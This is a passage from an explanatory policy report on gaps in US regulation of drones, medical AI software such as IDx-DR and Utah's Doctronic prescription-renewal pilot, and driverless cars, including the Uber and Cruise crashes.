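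*Causby* is about property, and it leaves open which government may regulate low-altitude airspace. A person can own air in which the FAA sets the traffic rules, just as a person can own land that a city zones. A federal trial court in Massachusetts addressed the regulatory question in 2017, in *Singer v. City of Newton*. Newton required drone owners to register with the city and banned flights beyond the operator's sight. It also banned flights below 400 feet over private land, and at any height over city land, unless the landowner gave permission. Michael Singer, a certified drone pilot who lived in Newton, sued.

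The court struck down all four rules because they conflicted with federal law. The FAA generally kept small drones below 400 feet, so Newton's height rule left operators almost nowhere to fly them without asking each landowner. The court did not accept Singer's broader argument that federal law leaves no room for local drone rules, and it told Newton it could redraft the ordinance. It did not decide how far a narrower rule could go, such as one protecting a school playground at certain hours, and its decision does not bind other courts.

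A city's strongest power is therefore over the launch pad, but if it refuses permission, the pharmacy can put the pad in the next town and still fly over the city. San Diego is in a similar position with Waymo's cars, although a drone company needs land that some local government will let it use.

### A radio regulator and foreign drones

In December 2025 the FCC added new foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, a register of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC will not authorise new equipment on the list, and without that authorisation a company generally cannot import or sell a device that transmits by radio, as almost every drone does. The FCC could therefore keep a new model off the American market for reasons that had little to do with radio interference, even if the FAA had no objection to it. Models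 the FCC had already authorised could stay on sale, and their owners could keep flying them.

The worries behind the decision included spying, sabotage and dependence on foreign suppliers, subjects on which the FCC's engineers have no special knowledge. A group of executive-branch agencies, rather than the FCC, made the security finding, and the statute behind the list requires the FCC to act on such findings. In January 2026 the FCC exempted some drones, including models the Pentagon had already cleared, again on the advice of a security department.

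The listing is a sensible use of an existing power if the finding behind it is sound, since the FCC already controls what goes on sale and Congress did not have to create a drone import office. But the test for listing is national security, so it does not cover whether fire services will fly old drones for longer because they cannot replace them, or whether the substitutes are less reliable. The FAA is responsible for those questions, but the listing did not require its approval.

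### El Paso, February 2026

Late on 10 February 2026, the FAA ordered the airspace over El Paso, Texas, closed for ten days, but reopened it after about eight hours. Airlines cancelled fourteen flights, and some medical evacuation flights had to take other routes. El Paso's mayor heard about the closure only after the FAA had issued the alert.

After the FAA closed airspace over El Paso, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the agency and the Defense Department had dealt with an incursion by Mexican cartel drones. An Associated Press report in The Texas Tribune (2026), citing unnamed sources, said instead that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, use an anti-drone laser near Fort Bliss without coordinating with the FAA, which then closed the airspace to protect airliners. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem later gave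 an account much closer to the AP's than to Duffy's. She called the laser incident a "joint agency" mission and said the government was still working on communication, according to PBS NewsHour's *Laser incident that caused El Paso airspace closure was 'joint agency' mission* (2026).

The laser's target is less clear. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), an official said that border officers had shot down a suspected cartel drone, which now appears to have been a party balloon. OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the laser had not hit a target. In June a New Mexico congressman was still asking for an official report on the cause (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

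Whether the use of the laser at El Paso was lawful is disputed, so the case may involve more than a failure to communicate between two agencies acting within their powers. The FAA's power to close the airspace is not seriously in doubt.

Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, told senators that 14 months of coordination had preceded the incident and that the law did not require FAA approval. He was right about approval. The U.S. Code's *§ 130i. Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* requires the Defense Secretary to coordinate with the FAA before using counter-drone powers in a way that might affect aviation safety, but it does not give the FAA a veto. If the Transportation Secretary warns of harm to civil aviation, the Defense Secretary must consult on how to reduce it. Under the section's express terms, neither department gains the other's powers.

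The Pentagon may still have broken the duty to coordinate, because fourteen months of meetings would count for little if the FAA never got the data it needed to assess the risk. The FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied that data, according to a letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth in her office's *Duckworth Demands Joint Investigation into Trump Administration's Failures* (2026). In a closed briefing, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said of El Paso that "it was not well coordinated". The New York Times also reviewed internal emails in which an FAA lawyer repeatedly warned that the agency would close the airspace unless uncoordinated laser tests stopped.

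Another weakness in Ditlevson's defence is that the Pentagon's reading of its own law may not settle what the border officers who, by most accounts, fired the laser were allowed to do. Section 130i authorises the Pentagon's own personnel and contractors to protect sites that the Pentagon has designated. Border officers work for Homeland Security, which has a separate counter-drone statute. That statute also requires coordination with the FAA, according to the text in LegalFix's *§ 124n. Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, which predates amendments made in December 2025.

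Before the closure, the risk to airliners nearly fit the definition of a gap. The Pentagon knew about the laser but had no power over flights, and the FAA, which did, lacked the information to judge the laser. The FAA could not forbid the laser, so it stopped the flights. This protected passengers but shut a city's airport over a hazard that nobody had yet measured.

About two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, southeast of El Paso. The drone turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection, and the FAA closed more airspace. FLYING's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure* describes a lack of communication between the agencies. This time the military and Customs and Border Protection had failed to keep track of each other's equipment, so better contact between the Pentagon and the FAA alone would not have prevented the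 incident.

The FAA and the Pentagon tested the laser together in March. On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that, with proper safety controls, the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico*, reported that an agreement between the two agencies allows the government to use it along the southern border. The finding suggests that the Pentagon's confidence in the laser may have been justified, but does not show that the same controls were in place in February. The closure also looks more avoidable, because the agencies needed only about two months to finish an assessment they could have done first.

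Similar disputes could arise elsewhere. Breaking Defense's *As Dems push for briefing on El Paso incident* (2026) reports that the military services can now choose, independently of the FAA, which sites to protect, but must still coordinate the plan for defending each one. Section 130i requires the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the FAA to set up a committee that meets at least three times a year. Homeland Security is not a founding member, but the three agencies could invite it to join.

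### Who may disable a drone

An angry neighbour can legally do very little to stop the pharmacy's drone. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting it down can be a serious crime even if the flight was a trespass under state law. Jamming its radio would violate section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids deliberate interference with authorised radio signals. Intercepting the signals can also break the federal Wiretap Act. Anyone who wants to disable a drone needs an exception from Congress.

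| Who | Source of the power | What they may protect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Section 130i, until the end of 2030 | Designated military sites and missions | Must coordinate with the FAA but does not need its approval |
| Homeland Security and Justice Departments | Section 124n, through 2028 | Certain federal sites, missions and major events | Must coordinate with the FAA |
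| State, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies | SAFER SKIES Act, in force since December 2025 | People, critical infrastructure, prisons and large venues under credible threat | Federal training, approved equipment and FCC permission to transmit |
| Landowners and private companies | No general exception | Nothing by force | Can report the drone or sue its operator |

Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026) gives the expiry date for Homeland Security and Justice's counter-drone authority. The Energy Department has similar authority at some nuclear sites.

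The SAFER SKIES Act made the largest recent change. *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains how the Act works under an interim rule of July 2026. An agency needs one certificate to detect and track drones, warn their operators or confiscate the aircraft. It needs another, from the FBI's training centre, to disrupt a drone's controls, or take over or destroy the drone. Officers may use only equipment from federal lists, and their agencies must plan and report their operations. The Act gives officers authority only when there is a credible threat.

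The Act exempts police from laws such as the Wiretap Act and the ban on destroying aircraft, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). But it does not exempt them from the Communications Act, as CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, stresses. This is a problem because jamming is one of the main ways to stop a drone. In July, FCC staff tried to solve it by giving police temporary permission to transmit and ruling that officers who follow the federal scheme share the federal government's immunity from section 333 of the Communications Act.

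CTIA asked the FCC to reconsider the interim rule, arguing that only people acting as the government's agents can share its immunity, whereas the rule treats local police as acting independently. It also wanted safeguards for ordinary communications and, at a minimum, a monitored pilot programme before police start jamming widely. The legal objection has some merit, because the FCC cannot create an exception that Congress withheld, just as it could not give itself power over telephone service within a state. The FCC's best answer is that Congress expressly let police disrupt drones by radio, and a strict reading of section 333 would make much of that permission useless.

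Private companies still depend on the police. A power company may be the first to see a drone circling its substation, but it cannot disable the drone and has to find a certified agency with the right equipment nearby. Even that agency may soon be unable to jam the drone, because the FCC's temporary permission, which lasts 180 days from early July 2026, will expire around the end of December unless the FCC extends or replaces it.

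## Authority divided by declared purpose and by profession: medical software

The FDA's authority over a program depends largely on the program's intended use, whereas a drone is an aircraft whatever its maker calls it. The states, rather than the FDA, license the doctors who use the program. This division worked reasonably well while software only advised doctors, but it is harder to apply to a program that diagnoses patients or renews their prescriptions itself.

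### One program, two labels

A program is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease. The FDA judges that intention from labels and advertising, but also from what the program does. Even low-risk software can come under FDA oversight if its marketing refers to disease, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. European device law also depends on the maker's declared purpose, and the EU AI Act applies in addition to it.

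In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. The maker must intend the software to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
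2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Suppose a program takes a patient's medical details, works out which class of over-the-counter allergy drug will probably help most, and lists the drugs in that class. The program is not a device if the maker sells it to doctors and explains how it reaches its recommendations, but the same program is a device if sold to people with hay fever, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. The FDA may still decide, at its own discretion, not to enforce device rules against the consumer version, as it does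 with some low-risk software.

Relabelling software as a tool for doctors does not always exempt it from regulation as a device. A program that examines a photograph of a skin lesion for cancer is a device even if only doctors use it, because it analyses a medical image. The FDA also does not exempt software for time-critical decisions, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to check the software's reasoning and people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions.

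Under the guidance, software that gives a doctor one specific directive instead of a list of options remains a device, because the FDA regards the directive as replacing the doctor's judgment. Since January, however, the agency has said it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy can cover a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests, but not a version that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours.

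The FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter, and critics including the current chairman of the Senate health committee argued that it added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for a change of this size. The agency still has power over single-answer software but has declined to use it, so a later commissioner could reverse the policy without going to Congress.

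### Four questions for four bodies

FDA authorisation lets a maker sell a device for a stated use. It doesn't settle who will pay for the device or who may act on its results.

| Question | Who answers it | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe and effective for its stated use? | The FDA | Whether the maker may sell it as a medical device |
| Will public insurance pay? | The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) | Whether clinics can recover the cost of using it on publicly insured patients |
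| Who may practise medicine? | State licensing agencies and medical boards | Who may diagnose and prescribe, and who loses that right |
| Do the sellers describe it honestly? | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Whether they can keep making their claims |

These questions are mostly separate. A device can be safe but not worth public money, and a doctor can use a good device carelessly. The FTC can also pursue a false claim about a wellness app that is not a medical device. The clearest overlap is in advertising, where a false medical claim can interest both the FTC and the FDA.

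### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina without early symptoms and eventually cause blindness. Regular screening prevents most of this blindness, but there are too few eye specialists to examine everyone. The software IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, was built for primary care clinics. A briefly trained staff member photographs the patient's retinas, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. No doctor checks the images before the result appears.

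The company tested it on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease. Certified photographers took a more elaborate set of images of the same patients, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The company had fixed the pass marks in advance. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, the results were:

| Measure | Result | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
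| Patients with the disease whom the software caught (sensitivity) | 87.2% | 85% |
| Patients without it whom the software cleared (specificity) | 90.7% | 82.5% |

The software therefore missed about one in eight patients who had the disease and wrongly flagged about one in eleven who did not. The margin of error for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be slightly below the pass mark. Patients with a negative result should be tested again in twelve months, which may catch a case the first test missed.

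The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, its first authorisation of an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The agency used its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device that pose low or moderate risk. National reimbursement began only in 2021, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*. A dedicated billing code for automated retinal analysis took effect the same year. The American Medical Association, a private body, writes these codes, while CMS decides what Medicare pays.

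For nearly three years, then, a clinic could lawfully use the system but had no dedicated billing code for it. CMS was right not to treat the FDA's decision as settling the question of payment. But some of the wait was probably avoidable, because the main trial results already existed in 2018 and the payment work could have started sooner.

No state had to license IDx-DR as a doctor, and it avoided a dispute over who was practising medicine by doing one narrow task and leaving the next decision to a person. The FDA authorised it for health care providers to use, and it refers patients who need treatment to a human specialist, so in practice its diagnosis works much like a laboratory result. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract and describes this arrangement as exceptional.

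### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah residents could start renewing prescriptions through an AI system from Doctronic, a company that also runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks whether the drug is working, what else she takes and whether her health has changed. If it finds no problem, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

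The system can renew about 190 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants. It cannot start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The company also left out injectable drugs as a precaution.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing. Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules against prescription renewals by Doctronic's AI. It made a similar promise to doctors whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. A renewal can therefore carry the name of a doctor who has never dealt with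 the patient.

The agreement is not a medical licence, and it expressly disclaims state endorsement of the technology. It leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permits it needs. Margaret Woolley Busse, head of the Utah Department of Commerce, said in the department's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that the AI office gives companies "the certainty necessary" to develop their products, but Doctronic got that certainty only about state licensing law.

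The agreement's first term ended on 24 October 2026, and it allows one extension of up to a year. It sets out three phases of review by doctors:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase one is too small to reveal rare dangers. If the system made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 500, there would be about a 60% chance that the first 250 patients included no such case. Reviewing the next 1,000 patients as well would cut that chance to about 8%. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two differently, with the company checking only 10% of cases. The chance of having reviewed no dangerous case by the end of that phase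 would then still be about 50%.

### What the first results show

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious. The AI office welcomed this caution in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

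The state also gives a higher figure, 97%, for recommended renewals that either the first or a second doctor found appropriate. The second review could only raise this figure, because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had not approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new stomach ulcer, either doctor could approve a blood thinner without knowing that it had become dangerous. The state has since begun an independent review.

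Even 97% is below the figure given at the launch. A state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). That number seems to come from the company's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's 99.2% of the time. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a drug someone has taken for years is still safe.

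About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its progress page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

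### The doctors object

The state's medical board learned of the programme only after it had gone live. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The eleven members who signed the letter argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later said that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months.

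The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory. These are fair answers on the immediate danger, but they don't explain why the board heard so late. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic had promised to share its results with the board and presented the pilot as a chance for the board to develop policy.

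The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing medical records. Those records would show an ulcer that a patient didn't mention, at least when another doctor has recorded it. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

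Michelle Mello of Stanford, whom TechTarget cites, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if a prescribing error injures someone. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received. Utah's wider programme has grown. In April the state reassured the board that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state had approved an AI from another company, Nolla Health, to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two more new pilots, one for refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. The expansion has some medical support, since two large health systems, Intermountain and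 University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### Device, practitioner or both?

Utah and Doctronic are right that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, but that doesn't put the software outside the FDA's authority. The FDA regulates X-ray machines as devices even though reading an X-ray is medical practice.

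The exemption for decision-support software is unlikely to cover Doctronic's system for long. During phase one, the company can argue that the AI only prepares a recommendation for a doctor to accept or reject. That argument already has a weakness because the chatbot deals directly with patients. It fails once renewals reach the pharmacy before any doctor has seen them, because the software then replaces a doctor's judgment.

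The system is best seen as a device under federal law that does a practitioner's work under state law. Neither the FDA nor a state licensing body has approved it in the ordinary way. Doctronic could argue instead that refills are paperwork, and its proposal to Utah calls them "repetitive administrative tasks". But the same proposal promises a medical history that follows a licensed doctor's decision-making, and the company would struggle to present refills to the FDA as paperwork while stressing the medicine to Utah.

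The FDA has not said publicly whether Doctronic needs its permission. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought authorisation. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," said Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder.

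A second difficulty is that federal law limits prescribing to licensed professionals, and Utah cannot waive that limit. Naming a doctor as the prescriber may help Doctronic, though no court seems to have tested the arrangement. A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the bill as a sign that, until it passes, the law is at least unsettled.

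Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the same university, thinks AI systems should have to earn something like a doctor's licence by meeting common national standards. He also thinks Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The comparison with IDx-DR supports him. That software had to pass a trial of the exact task it would perform, against thresholds its maker had set beforehand. Doctronic began with a study of a different task. Its agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum results.

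### Approving changes in advance

An FDA authorisation covers a device as the agency reviewed it, but makers of AI devices want to keep improving them with new data. A significant change normally needs a new application. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

The maker submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the specific changes the maker expects to make and how it will carry out and test each one, including the data it will use and the results an update must achieve. The plan also assesses what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it without applying again. The maker cannot release an update under the plan if it fails its tests, and an update that gives the device a new intended use needs a new review.

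For example, the maker of an eye-screening system could plan to retrain it on photographs from more clinics, and promise to release the new version only if it still exceeded 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity on images not used in training. Switching cameras is a larger change. When the company behind IDx-DR paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image of each eye instead of two, it ran a new study at eight primary care sites. The FDA advised on the study's design and statistics, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

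Utah has a looser arrangement. The director of the AI office can approve changes to Doctronic's proposal in writing, after consulting the licensing division. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many of its referrals too cautious. That may be sensible, but reducing unnecessary referrals may also reduce necessary ones. A test with a fixed pass mark would show whether the change was safe before patients depended on it.

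### Chatbots that give medical advice

People also ask general chatbots about chest pains, rashes and whether they can take two drugs together. If a chatbot's maker declares only a general purpose, the FDA has little basis for treating it as medical software. If the agency did so anyway, the decision-support exemption would not apply, because the advice goes to patients.

It is unclear what the FDA would then test. The IDx-DR trial worked because it covered one disease in a defined group of patients, with a reliable way to check each answer. Anyone may ask a chatbot about any disease. A change control plan would also fit poorly, because a new model can alter the answers on every medical subject at once, and the maker could not list those changes beforehand. The FDA has a policy for products that combine medical and other functions, but the two are difficult to separate when the same model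 performs both.

The other three bodies are no better placed. State boards license people, and Utah's waiver works only because it covers a single task and a fixed list of drugs. CMS has no defined medical service to pay for. The FTC can act if a company lies about its chatbot's accuracy, but a chatbot can give dangerous advice even if the company advertises it truthfully.

Doctronic offers both kinds of service. Before the pilot began, its free chatbot had handled more than 14 million conversations with people trying to understand their health. Utah gets monthly reports on renewals of drugs that a doctor has already chosen, but its agreement with Doctronic does not cover the chatbot and so requires no reports on conversations in which people describe new symptoms.

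## What counts as a gap, and how gaps arise

Probably no American regulator has clear power over dangerous medical advice from an honestly advertised chatbot, so it is a gap in the plainest sense. People also use "gap" for areas where a regulator has plenty of power. UC Davis' *Identifying AV Policy Gaps* calls driving software federally unregulated, although NHTSA has long been able to write standards for it. Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, see potential gaps in oversight because driverless cars blur the line between vehicle and operator. That can leave an agency without power or lead two agencies to expect each other to act.

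| Situation | What is missing | Example | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power | Legal authority over the risk | Bad medical advice from an honestly advertised general chatbot | The legislature |
| Missing tool | A workable way to apply existing authority | Traffic tickets for cars without drivers | The legislature, or sometimes the agency |
| Unused power | A decision to act | Uber's road tests in Arizona before March 2018 | The regulator, or whoever directs it |
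| Divided information | A full account in the hands of someone who can act on it | The Cruise crash of October 2023 | The regulators, by demanding and sharing reports |

If a regulator knows about a danger and doesn't use its powers to address it, it has failed at its job, but this isn't a gap in the strict sense. But regulators that leave their powers unused often haven't asked many questions either, so they lack information about the danger.

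### Choosing not to regulate

The Texas legislature chose not to require permits for driverless cars until May 2026 and kept cities from stepping in when the cars blocked traffic. Texans who disliked the result disagreed with their lawmakers about policy, so it would be misleading to describe the risk as one everybody had overlooked.

The FDA made a similar choice about some medical software that gives a single answer, and it published the policy, so critics can hold the agency responsible if a patient is harmed.

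A decision not to regulate should at least mean that someone with authority considered the particular risk and openly left it unregulated. A governor who welcomes an industry to the state may not have considered each way it could cause deaths.

### Unused power: the death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no regulatory authority, reported on the crash in November 2019.

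The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one some months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the recordings it had of them.

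California had already shown that a state could impose stricter requirements. In December 2016 its DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them. Ducey had ordered state agencies in 2015 to support such testing, and Arizona required no safety application. Eight days after Herzberg died, Ducey suspended Uber's tests, so the state evidently had some power over them.

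NHTSA invited developers to publish safety assessments of their systems voluntarily, and it did not evaluate the assessments it received. Uber published its first one after the crash. NHTSA had the authority to compel companies to provide information, and it did so three years later with its crash-reporting order.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and evaluate them. It wanted Arizona to require companies to submit an application explaining how they would manage the risk of inattentive test drivers, and to have experts review it. Such an application would have addressed the weakness that killed Herzberg, but it might not have saved her. Uber could have submitted a good plan and then failed to follow it, much as it failed to review its own recordings.

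Ducey and NHTSA could both say that they had deliberately chosen a light approach to the technology in general, but the NTSB's findings give little sign that either had considered what a lone, bored employee might do. After the crash, nobody could claim to be unaware of the danger, and the NTSB criticised Arizona for still having no application process in 2019.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the employee in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. When no one is in the driver's seat, prosecutors have no driver to charge.

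### A missing tool: traffic tickets

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They let it go without a ticket because there was no driver to cite.

California officers could ticket driverless cars for parking violations because a parking ticket attaches to the car, and its owner pays. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, cites city figures showing that San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines of $957,008. For a moving violation, such as an illegal turn, an officer normally gives the ticket to the driver, who signs a promise to appear in court. State law already treated whoever engages the technology as the operator of a driverless car, which could mean the company, so traffic law applied to Waymo. But driverless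 cars had "gotten away with" moving violations, as the Miami Herald (2026) put it, because the roadside procedure still needed a human driver to take the ticket.

California's Assembly Bill 1777 (2024) created a substitute for a traffic ticket. Since 1 July 2026, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees an alleged violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer. The officer can tell the car's remote operator about the notice and leave it with the registration papers. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous.

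The notice carries no fine. Under the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, it doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it. Critics cited by Land Line objected that the bill set no consequence for receiving one. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) identifies another weakness: police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on companies to report their own violations. A company that hides a notice risks its permit only if the DMV learns of it. Requiring police to send a copy would be an easy improvement.

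The missing fine matters less, because a company has much more reason to fear losing part of its permit. Parking fines averaging about $115 did not stop Waymo from parking illegally. It received almost as many parking tickets in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, though its growing fleet may explain the increase.

Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke permits. When cars run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, repeatedly blocked streets and one hit a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV had to rely on Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The DMV can now limit the number of cars, their hours, and the roads and weather in which they drive, or require a person on board.

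The DMV used this power against Waymo on 11 November 2026. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and that a widely shared video showed another trying to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV barred the company from freeways but let the rest of its service continue. Under the old rules, the DMV could only have stopped all of Waymo's driverless service in California or asked for cooperation. Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, although the order covers only California.

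AB 1777 also gave emergency services ways to move a stalled fleet. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer a dedicated line within 30 seconds, and officials can send an electronic message telling cars to avoid an area.

### Divided information: the Cruise crash

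On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles an hour.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Company leaders were focused on news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. Their staff planned to play regulators a 45-second recording and answer questions without raising the dragging themselves, but the plan went badly.

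| Contact on 3 October | What Cruise showed or told them | When Cruise handed over the full recording | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, morning video call | A recording that failed before the dragging, with no spoken mention of it | 1:40 p.m. that day | Opened an investigation on 16 October; later imposed a penalty |
| DMV, 11:30 a.m. meeting | Most Cruise staff recalled the full recording, with glitches; the DMV recalled one that ended at the first stop. No spoken mention | 13 October | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October |
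| CPUC, telephone call at about 12:30 p.m. | An account that left out the dragging | 19 October, after a formal request | Ordered Cruise to justify itself, then imposed a penalty |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. video call | The full recording, repeatedly; Cruise confirmed that the car had moved with the woman underneath | Shown in the meeting | Had no power over the permits |

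The city officials understood on the first afternoon what had happened, but could not suspend Cruise's operations. NHTSA had the recording by then and could pursue a recall, which takes time. The DMV could take the cars off the road at once, but it learned of the dragging from another government agency, which it did not name in its order. Cruise's driverless cars kept running in San Francisco for three weeks with software that might have caused them to drag someone else. A call between officials on 3 October could have made that period much shorter.

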